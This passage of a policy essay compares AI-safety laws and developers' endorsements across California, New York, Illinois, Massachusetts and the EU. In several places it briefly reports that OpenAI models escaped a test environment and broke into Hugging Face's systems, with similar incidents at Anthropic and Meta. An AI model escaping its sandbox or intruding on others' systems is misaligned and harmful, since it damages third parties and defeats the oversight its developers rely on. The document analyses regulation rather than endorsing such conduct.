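Leading the Future may not have caused Bores's defeat. Lasher had worked for Hochul and for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and both endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support his campaign. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him better known. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take instructions from either of the AI companies that had shown such interest in the race.

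The election came too late to affect the terms of the RAISE Act, but the campaign was announced early enough that Hochul knew during the negotiations that AI investors and an OpenAI executive were prepared to spend heavily against the bill's sponsor. There is no evidence that this changed her demands, and she had her own reasons to want a law like California's. The campaign may have more effect on legislators elsewhere who are considering a similar bill, even if it did not decide this race. OpenAI supported the amended act while its president helped pay for a campaign to defeat the person who wrote it, which shows that a company's statement is an incomplete measure of its influence.

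### Whether the remaining duties matter

On one view, the cuts removed what mattered. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* describes the change from SB 1047 as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary disclosure. That is right about testing, but SB 53 makes disclosure compulsory. A stronger criticism is that the law requires developers to describe their precautions but doesn't require those precautions to be adequate. The penalties are also small, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company subject to the main duties.

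Supporters reply that SB 53 turned promises into enforceable duties. Before 2026, a Californian developer could publish a safety policy and ignore it, and the state had no frontier AI law to enforce against it. Now a large developer must follow the framework it publishes under SB 53 and must not make misleading claims about its compliance. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it endorsed the bill, saying that other leading developers already had similar practices and that the law would hold all of them to the same standard.

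SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Early that year, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* reported that the Office of Emergency Services had published interim contact details for reporting incidents but had not released its official reporting system. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said audits might return under California's next governor.

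Outsiders still can't tell how well developers comply with some of SB 53's duties. The public can read their frameworks and model reports, but incident reports and assessments of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, and it will not identify the developers. No fine or lawsuit under SB 53 became widely known in the law's first months. This could mean that companies obeyed it, that nobody detected their violations, or that the attorney general had other priorities.

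Two disputes from February 2026 show what SB 53 can and cannot enforce. Critics accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own policy required. If a developer's framework under SB 53 contains such a promise, the attorney general can sue the developer for breaking it, which no outsider could do when the promise was only voluntary. In the same month, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. SB 53 could not have prevented that, because it does not require developers to make such a commitment.

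The clearest test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin writes that the attack triggered none of California's disclosure or enforcement rules, and that OpenAI revealed its own role. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar incidents, which did not trigger the law either.

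The amendments of September 2025 may be the reason. The July text would have required developers to report any loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property". The September version removed the damage category. An intrusion that injured nobody but cost another company money might well have counted under the earlier wording, although a court could have read "damage" differently. New York's amended act has the same gap, because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if there is death or injury.

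The critics have the better case on this point. One cut, made to satisfy opponents, probably left the state with no right to be told about one of the most serious AI incidents so far. Supporters rely more on the duty to follow a published framework, which the attorney general has yet to test in a prominent case.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. Constantin calls OpenAI the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law.

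The request would address much of the gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed, but it was narrow. OpenAI asked for rules about the kind of failure it had just suffered, and did not ask for the audits or the $10 million maximum penalty to be restored. It was already tightening its own safeguards and would gain if its competitors had to do the same. The company said that, without substantial federal legislation, it supported what it called reverse federalism, in which states adopt compatible rules that could become the basis for a national standard.

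California's legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, so OpenAI left legislators ten days to act that year. Its support for SB 53 came almost eleven months after Newsom signed the bill, too late to have helped it pass. An attempt to add OpenAI's proposals to the law in 2027 would better test the company's influence, because it would have stated its position before legislators settled the text.

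## The state bills of 2026, where support came late or was divided

On 9 September 2026, nineteen days after it asked California to strengthen SB 53, OpenAI endorsed two more of the state's AI bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both concern the independent auditors who check AI systems. The legislature had already passed them, and Governor Newsom signed them the same day. OpenAI's announcement therefore can't have influenced the legislature's votes, even though a tally of endorsements and outcomes would include both as bills that OpenAI supported and California adopted.

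### What the date of an endorsement can show

Support that a developer announces after a bill's final vote did not cause the result. Neither did support announced once the bill was certain to pass, though it is harder to say when passage became certain. Outsiders can check the timing without access to private conversations, because votes and public statements are dated.

Late support can still affect decisions that haven't been made. A governor may find it easier to sign a bill that a leading developer has just praised, and the next bill's sponsor can cite that praise when a trade association claims the industry can't accept the idea.

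The test can mislead if a company tells a senator in March that it has no objection to a bill but doesn't say so publicly until September. Early support is also harder to interpret than late support, because a developer that endorses a bill in April may be helping it pass or may already expect it to pass anyway.

### SB 813 and AB 1405 from introduction to signature

Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 813 in February 2025. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises each version of the bill. In an early one, the attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models as safe. If someone injured by a certified model sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. A Senate committee shelved the bill in May 2025, and McNerney brought it back in January 2026 without this protection for developers.

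AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors. By the summer of 2026 she was working with SB 813's author, and at that stage SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

The votes in the table come from LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

| Date | Event | Still undecided afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | The Senate passes SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 | Assembly vote, final text, signature |
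| 1 July | The Assembly's privacy committee approves it by 11 to 2 | Assembly vote, final text, signature |
| August | Anthropic backs SB 813 and AB 1405, and legislators amend SB 813 three times | Signature, and any votes not yet taken |
| 30 August | The Assembly passes SB 813 by 67 to 6, and the Senate accepts the changes with nobody against | Signature |
| 9 September | OpenAI endorses both bills, and Newsom signs them | How the state carries them out |

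The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the July hearing, *SB 813* (2026), lists no frontier developer for or against the bill. SB 813 had therefore passed one house and a committee of the other, both by wide margins, before Anthropic or OpenAI endorsed it. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended.

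Anthropic's support came in the same month as the final votes, so it could have affected the margin. None of the seven senators who had opposed SB 813 in January voted against it in August. Anthropic may have helped persuade them, but by then legislators had also made the bill milder, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 813 came so late that it could have affected only Newsom's decision to sign, and it probably didn't affect that much. The bill reached him on 8 September and he signed it the next day. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reports that OpenAI announced its support at around the time Newsom's office announced the signing. If OpenAI had told him privately beforehand, that might have reassured him, but he had other reasons to sign. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess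 Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as carrying out a main recommendation of an expert panel that Newsom himself had appointed. An Anthropic researcher had also just left the industry with a public warning about AI escaping human control, and politicians of both parties were calling for new rules.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, announced the endorsements in a post of 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that the company had not previously endorsed some of the four California bills it was now backing, and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. He also wrote that the bills had already passed the legislature.

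### Rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

SB 813 as enacted, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how it will recognise "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The company being assessed may pay the auditor at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the auditor's conclusions. Each auditor must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

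AB 1405 applies more widely, to anyone who audits the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, only registered auditors may do this work from 1 January 2029. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. An earlier version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, would have made auditors enrol from 2027.

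Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor, and SB 813 explicitly rules out that reading. At the signing, Bauer-Kahan said "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But a frontier developer in California can still check its own compliance with SB 53, because legislators removed that law's audit clause before passing it. The new laws make a future audit requirement easier to write, since legislators would no longer have to settle who counts as an auditor.

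The July version of SB 813 would have had a new state commission write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and a stricter one for developers that wanted to show they went beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no commission of seven people could have the expertise to cover health care, transport, cybersecurity and everything else that uses AI. TechNet objected to California having its own definition of what exceeds compliance. In August, legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards, leaving the agency to draw on standards that others had written.

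These cuts addressed much of what the two groups had complained about, though it isn't clear who obtained them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, another trade association, still opposed the two bills because it thought they would create a separate Californian regime before national and international standards were finished. Gizmodo presented the laws as having the industry's approval, which was true of OpenAI and Anthropic but not of these associations.

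Late support may have mattered more for what came next. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the laws' deadlines about a year early and convened experts to recommend stronger rules. According to Mondaq, his order also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier developers' offices and advancing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. By then he knew that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the basic idea of outside assessment, so their endorsements could have influenced the order. But the public alarm of the previous fortnight would also explain why he wanted to move faster.

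### Illinois requires the audits

Illinois SB 315 is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. It otherwise largely follows SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and duty to publish a safety framework. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The state can see the full report, and the public gets a summary.

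OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill while it was before the legislature, according to a Capitol News Illinois report carried by WTOP. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead the way with aligned rules. TechNet complained on 20 May that, without national standards for auditors, the bill would leave private companies to make highly subjective judgements about safety. Both chambers passed the bill in May, the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, and Governor JB Pritzker later signed it.

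Two leading developers backed the Illinois bill early enough to have helped, unlike OpenAI with the California bills. The Illinois bill included audits, which survived a trade association's objections. SB 53, an otherwise very similar bill, had lost its audit clause a year earlier, when California's legislators removed it to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after that. This difference is what one would expect if developers' support gives legislators the confidence to overrule a trade group.

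But AI systems were more capable in May 2026 than in September 2025, and Illinois legislators could build on laws that two other large states had already passed. The vote was also nearly unanimous, so the bill could probably have passed without support from OpenAI and Anthropic, unless that support was the reason almost nobody opposed it. The case does show that a trade association's opposition is not enough to keep audits out of a bill when prominent developers support the bill.

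Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors check only whether a developer is following its own framework. A developer that promises four precautions and takes all four will pass, even if the model is still dangerous. Wisor called the law a huge step forward but wanted outsiders to judge how risky the models themselves are and whether the models are ready for release. The audits are untested because the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2028.

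### Why developers accepted audits

Anthropic had to change its position only slightly. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes it as saying in March 2024 that third-party testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that companies and governments should first experiment to find out what worked. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and compared AI models to aircraft. He wanted qualified outsiders to test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He thought models that failed to meet high safety standards should be withheld or withdrawn.

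OpenAI moved further, at least on the role of states. OpenAI (2025) had argued against duplicate state requirements in its August letter to Newsom. When it endorsed SB 813, it still preferred that Congress set the rules for independent assessment, but it was willing for California to start.

The trade groups changed their positions least. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other associations wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no proper standards. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors rather than a lack of interest in audits. That seems generous, because TechNet then opposed SB 813, which proposed such a framework. Some of its specific complaints about the bill's design were reasonable, but it may simply not want state audits.

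Part of the explanation for the developers' change is that the audits they accepted would cost them little.

| Proposal | What a frontier developer would have to do | Developers' positions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Nothing, unless another law requires an audit | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour |
| SB 315, Illinois | Hire an auditor every year to check its compliance | Anthropic and OpenAI in favour |
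| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Hire an evaluator every four months to assess catastrophic risks | Anthropic at odds with OpenAI and Google |

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the two less demanding audit proposals but disagreed on the most demanding one. This is what one would expect if the companies were weighing the burden of each audit rather than deciding whether they supported audits in general. But three proposals are too few to establish a pattern, and they also differ in other ways.

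Uniform rules were another attraction, especially for OpenAI. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published in July, the company welcomed the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard. Legislators estimate that these three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so a company operating in all three gains a lot if their requirements match. This helps explain why OpenAI would back a bill modelled on SB 53, but not why it would accept audits, the main difference between the Illinois bill and California's law. Accepting them would make sense only if OpenAI thought audits were coming anyway. That was a reasonable guess by the summer, since a draft bill in Congress would have required them twice a year.

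Some observers suspect that OpenAI wants to burden its rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who heads an AI control systems company, said that the monitoring OpenAI had asked California to add to SB 53 could create a "moat" around established companies. He saw no contradiction in thinking that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had told Newsom the year before that large firms can absorb compliance costs and young ones often can't.

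As with SB 53, the argument is weaker for SB 315 because the law exempts smaller companies. Audits could still be harder on a large competitor with a poorer safety record, or on a start-up about to cross the threshold. But a safety law is largely meant to make careless companies improve their practices, so a wish to burden such a competitor would not make the law a bad one.

The year's safety incidents, the most obvious explanation for the change, can account for at most part of it. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI had backed SB 315 before it passed in May, and Amodei had called for mandatory testing in June. The attack may well explain why OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September after saying nothing publicly in July, although Lehane cited growing capabilities rather than the company's own failures. On the day of the endorsement, Republican senator Josh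 Hawley wrote to OpenAI asking for details of the attack. Supporting two laws that had already passed and required no audits was an easy way for OpenAI to show that it took the problem seriously.

Low cost and the expectation that audits were coming explain the most here. They would lead a company to back an annual compliance check in Illinois and welcome California's rules for auditors, while resisting anything much stricter. The July attack probably affected when OpenAI spoke up in California, and how warmly.

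### Two bills that divided the developers

In April 2026, OpenAI also supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), the bill would have limited lawsuits against AI developers over "critical harms", for example if a model killed or badly injured at least 100 people, did at least $1 billion in property damage, or helped someone develop a biological or nuclear weapon. To qualify for protection, a developer would have had to show that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and that it had published safety and transparency reports.

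SB 3444 is best treated as a comparison case, not as an outside safety proposal. It calls for developers to publish reports, but its main effect would be to protect them from liability. A developer that was careless but not reckless could have escaped liability for a catastrophe, whereas SB 1047 would have let California sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care to prevent one. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported SB 3444, so its positions matched each bill's effect on its own legal exposure fairly closely.

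SB 3444 also resembles the early version of SB 813, which offered developers some legal protection in return for certification by an outside body. That exchange can be reasonable, since a company may be more willing to let outsiders examine its models if their approval would help it in court. But SB 3444 required less of developers and gave them more protection. Under the early version of SB 813, someone outside the company would have had to examine the model, and a victim could still have tried to prove negligence. In September, Lehane listed the state measures that OpenAI had supported, including SB 315 but not SB 3444.

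The Massachusetts proposal is closer to what Wisor wanted. It would require large AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. These evaluators can find a model dangerous even if its developer kept all its promises.

Anthropic was presumably the more favourable side. The policy framework it published in June would give independent evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of its latest risk report. The evaluators would publish a review saying whether they agreed with the developer's conclusions. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months, so regular evaluations would probably disrupt it less than they would a company starting from nothing. A developer loses little by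 backing a rule that resembles its own practice, and its competitors may have to spend more to catch up, though this doesn't make Anthropic's support insincere.

On 9 September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had supported independent audits in the frontier safety legislation that Massachusetts was still considering. The company may therefore have objected to the frequency of the evaluations, to their covering risk as well as compliance, or to something else in the proposal. Counting companies only as for or against a bill would miss such specific objections, which could decide what the final law requires.

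Bills that divide the developers also make it hard to test the claim that developers' endorsement decides what passes. If Massachusetts adopts evaluations every four months, Anthropic will have been on the winning side, and if it rejects them or settles for something like the Illinois audits, OpenAI and Google may have been. Either result would match some frontier developer's position. To learn anything about influence from such a case, a researcher would have to specify in advance which company's support was supposed to matter, then check whether legislators changed the text after that company objected.

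## The EU Code of Practice, which some developers declined to sign

On 18 July 2025, Meta said it would not sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Meta still had to meet the requirements behind the Code, because the EU had already put them into a law, the AI Act. The White House commitments, by contrast, placed no obligations on a company that refused them. The Code describes one accepted way of complying with the AI Act, and a company that declines it has to find another.

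Most of the other large American developers signed at least part of the Code. The case can therefore show what one developer's refusal achieves when the law applies either way, but not what would have happened if most had refused.

### Duties that apply with or without a signature

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 to any company that puts such a model on the European market. According to the European Commission, these companies must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. They must also share the documentation with businesses that build on their models, and with regulators on request.

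Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

Under Article 55 of the Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, a company with a systemic-risk model may rely on an approved code of practice to demonstrate compliance until Europe has a formal technical standard. A company that follows neither a code nor a standard has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission decides whether they are adequate.

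Suppose two companies train equally powerful models. The first signs the Code, writes the safety framework the Code describes, and expects the regulator to check whether it is following that framework. The second doesn't sign, so it designs its own procedure and has to persuade the regulator that the procedure does what the AI Act requires. The Act binds both companies, and either would break the law by ignoring a serious risk.

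Lawyers disagree about how much protection a company gets by signing. *AI Act*, by the law firm UGGC Avocats, describes signing as bringing a presumption of compliance, while Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* explains that following the Code does not guarantee compliance. The second reading is closer to Article 55, which gives the presumption only to companies that meet a formal standard. Signing makes it easier for a company to argue that it complies, but regulators could still reject that argument.

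### What a company gains by signing

The Commission offered companies several advantages for signing, though none of them was an exemption from the Act.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | All that apply to its models | The same |
| Showing compliance | Follow the Code | Explain its own measures to the regulator |
| August 2025 to August 2026 | Regulator treats incomplete measures as good faith | No such assurance |
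| Supervision since August 2026 | Focused on whether it follows the Code | Possibly more questions and more demands for access to models |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same |
| Setting the fine | Commission must consider its commitments under the Code | It has made no such commitments |

The European Commission said that during the first year it would not reproach signatories for failing to implement the whole code at once. But it could not fine anyone during that year, so the promise protected signatories less than it seems to. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance with the AI Act, whether or not they signed the code.

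The difference in supervision could matter more. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission told signatories that it would focus on monitoring their adherence to the Code. Companies that did not sign would have to explain how their own measures ensure compliance, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another firm, Paul, Weiss, read the Commission's guidelines as a warning that these companies should expect closer scrutiny, including more requests for information and for access to test their models.

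The effect on fines is less certain. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to receive smaller fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the Commission only to take commitments under a code into account. That could help a company that had honoured most of its commitments, but a specific promise could count against a company that had broken it.

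Either way, the fines are large enough to matter. A company with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began the drafting in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. The Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and national governments, while *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives nearly 1,000. The experts held three rounds of consultation and drew on more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

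These numbers show that the process was open, but they are weak evidence of who had influence. Developers had some of the same leverage as in the 2023 White House negotiations, since a code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission.

Developers had less leverage, though, because the Commission could lay down rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, under Article 56 in the text published by ai-act-law.eu. A company that helped to block the Code risked getting rules it liked less. The experts missed the Act's first deadline of 2 May, but the Commission published the Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

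Developers also had direct access to the regulator. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company welcomed "the direct engagement by the AI Office with industry", according to an excerpt published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, presented the Code as designed with AI stakeholders and suited to their needs, according to Hill. The signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. A company that signs can therefore influence both the Code's wording and how the regulator interprets it.

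### Did companies weaken it?

Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that industry found the Code too restrictive, while safety advocates thought its drafters deferred too much to industry. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, said the model providers had won important concessions.

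In the third draft of the code, the drafters dropped key performance indicators, the measures for judging whether a company had kept each commitment, and told readers not to expect them in the final version either. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reproduces their explanation that they had "sharpened" the commitments on reporting instead. The draft contained two commitments for all providers and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk, with the detailed measures in separate documents.

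Without such indicators, a company can more easily argue that it has done enough. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored the White House commitments. Better reporting is only a partial substitute, since a company may report fully on an inadequate precaution. But the European regulator can also demand documents and test the model itself, so vague wording does less harm here than in the White House commitments, under which nobody could do either.

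The drafters also had a legal reason for caution. The Commission maintains that the Code only helps companies meet their existing duties and can't create or extend any. The drafters would have had to remove any early proposal that went further than the Act, even if no company had complained. This makes it hard to tell whether they dropped a proposal to satisfy industry or to stay within the Act. The removal of the indicators is consistent with Benifei's charge, but it doesn't show that any developer asked for it.

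Whatever developers obtained in the Code, they could not use it to remove the Commission's own power to have models tested by outsiders. That power comes from the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted that July, explains how it works:

- Access: the Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that the company can't watch what the testers do.
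- Experts: when it appoints outside testers, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the company, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert who lacks the required independence or skill.
- Urgent cases: if there is a risk of serious harm and the company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep the model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings.

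In Europe, a developer that considered the Code's testing provisions too strict could decline to sign, but the Commission could still send in its own testers. Few of the American proposals gave a government this much power. Even SB 1047 and the Illinois law relied on auditors whom the developer hires.

### Who signed, and on what terms

Kroet (2025) reported that the European Commission's first list of signatories, released on 1 August 2025, had some 26 companies. By September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter.

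The list had 28 full signatories in April. Over the summer, eight names disappeared, including Lawise and the Cyber Institute, and one was added. It isn't clear why the eight left, but none was a frontier developer, so their departure hardly affects the comparison.

Companies that signed or expected to sign differed in how strongly they supported the Code. OpenAI announced within about a week of publication that it would sign. It saw the Code as a workable way to follow European rules and grow in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Microsoft's Smith said his company would probably sign but still needed to read the documents. Google agreed to sign, with reservations. Its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals or the exposure of trade secrets "could chill European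 model development and deployment", as *Google Will Sign EU's AI Code of Practice, Company Says* reported. On the five-step scale of endorsement, OpenAI's response counts as public approval and Google's as lukewarm approval.

Mistral, the leading French developer, joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. The Commission declined, and Mistral then signed the Code. Mistral had also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but as of December 2025 it had not published the safety policy they called for. The Code asks companies with systemic-risk models for a similar document. If Mistral writes one for its European regulator, that would be good evidence that a law can get a developer to produce a safety policy when a pledge did not.

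xAI's partial signature is easy to misread in a count of supporters and opponents. The company accepted the chapter about catastrophic risks, the one most relevant to outside safety proposals, and left itself to comply with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. Whatever it disliked about the Code was therefore probably in the other two chapters. But xAI had already released a model that exceeded a limit in its own safety policy, so its signature on the safety chapter is not much of a guide to what it will do.

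### Meta's reasons

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's refusal to sign the Code in a statement that began "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also thought the Code could slow down AI in Europe and harm the European companies that depended on AI.

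The Commission disagrees and says the Code adds nothing to the Act. Both sides have a point, because the Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify in detail what is enough. Any practical guide has to fill that gap, and a company can reasonably see the added detail as an extra demand. A developer that wants to contest the details has some reason not to promise to follow them. If the Commission later fines Meta, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

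Meta's complaints alone don't explain its refusal, since Google made similar ones and signed. The companies may have judged the legal risks differently, or Meta may have cared more about protesting publicly. Its refusal doesn't mean that it rejects safety frameworks in general. Meta had signed the White House and Seoul commitments and published its own policy, which it can offer to the Commission as part of its alternative means of compliance.

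No Chinese developer appears on the list of signatories, although companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot make some of the most capable openly available models. Their absence is weaker evidence than Meta's refusal, because Meta explained its decision. A company that never signs may object to the Code, think the AI Office is unlikely to pursue it, or just not have got round to signing.

The signatures are somewhat ambiguous as well. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta declined, but companies did sign the day before the Act imposed duties that would bind them anyway. Their support was partly what Hacker and Pierson call a strategic preference. They preferred the Code to the other ways of complying with the Act, which doesn't mean they wanted the Act itself.

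### The first requests for information

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by requesting information, obtaining access to models, ordering companies to correct problems and imposing fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Until then, the AI Office could only engage with companies informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Two days before the powers took effect, OpenAI set out how its safety work followed the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The timing suggests that OpenAI had the deadline in mind, though it had promised a year earlier to follow the Code.

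On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The requests covered safety, security and how the companies trained their models. They are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The Commission can fine a company for failing to answer or for giving incomplete or misleading information.

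The Commission did not at first name the recipients. In October, Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (Rhein-Zeitung, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic faced questions after their models' break-ins even though both had signed the whole Code. The Commission also questioned the Chinese companies, which had not signed.

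It is too early to tell whether the Commission treats signatories and non-signatories differently. Non-signatories may have received longer or more frequent requests for information, as the Commission warned in its guidelines, but neither the requests nor the replies are public. As far as is known, the Commission has not confirmed whether Meta or xAI received a request.

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies before the regulator, writes that the AI Office expected a company either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Companies with systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. If that expectation reflects how the AI Office judges alternatives, refusing to sign gains a company less than it seems to. Meta, which refused,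 may choose its own method, but the regulator would still measure the result against the Code.

The requests also show an advantage of the EU rules over US state laws. The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules, but the Commission could question OpenAI without first establishing that the attack met a legal definition. The European public has learned little from this so far. When reporters asked about the incidents, a spokesman for the Commission said only that it took them seriously and was in close contact with the companies.

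### Training summaries as a test of conduct

Outsiders can check whether companies have published the required summary of their training content. This requirement comes from the Act, so it applies whether or not a company signed the Code. The AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, searched for the summaries as enforcement began and reported the results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

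The researchers found 39 summaries and thought that about 20 models lacked one, not counting older models, which had a later deadline. They graded 38 of the summaries. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many companies said they had used Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, and none listed the websites it had collected data from. The researchers concluded that most companies were treating the summaries as a formality.

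Signatories did not set a consistently good example. Google published one document for a whole family of models, although the models differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral did better on this point, publishing separate summaries for models in the same family. Microsoft wrote that it "may" take certain steps to filter illegal content, so it is unclear whether it took them. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none that the researchers could find for GPT-5.6 Sol, though it may not have needed one if Sol is built on Luna and doesn't differ much from it.

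xAI provides the most useful comparison. It had declined to sign the transparency chapter, but it still published a summary for its Grok models. The researchers criticised the summary because its section on removing illegal content did not mention child sexual abuse material, but the company had not treated its refusal to sign as a reason to publish nothing. Among Chinese developers, the researchers found a summary only from MiniMax, which had not signed either.

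So some non-signatories met the duty, at least formally, and some signatories met it badly. The law may explain xAI's summary better than its attitude towards the Code does. The low rate among Chinese companies shows that the law is not equally effective on all companies, though they may also have had other reasons for not publishing. The grades are one group's preliminary judgement, not the regulator's, and a training summary is not evidence of how well a company tests for dangerous abilities. There is no similar public evidence for comparing Meta with the signatories on the safety chapter.

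### Was endorsement unnecessary?

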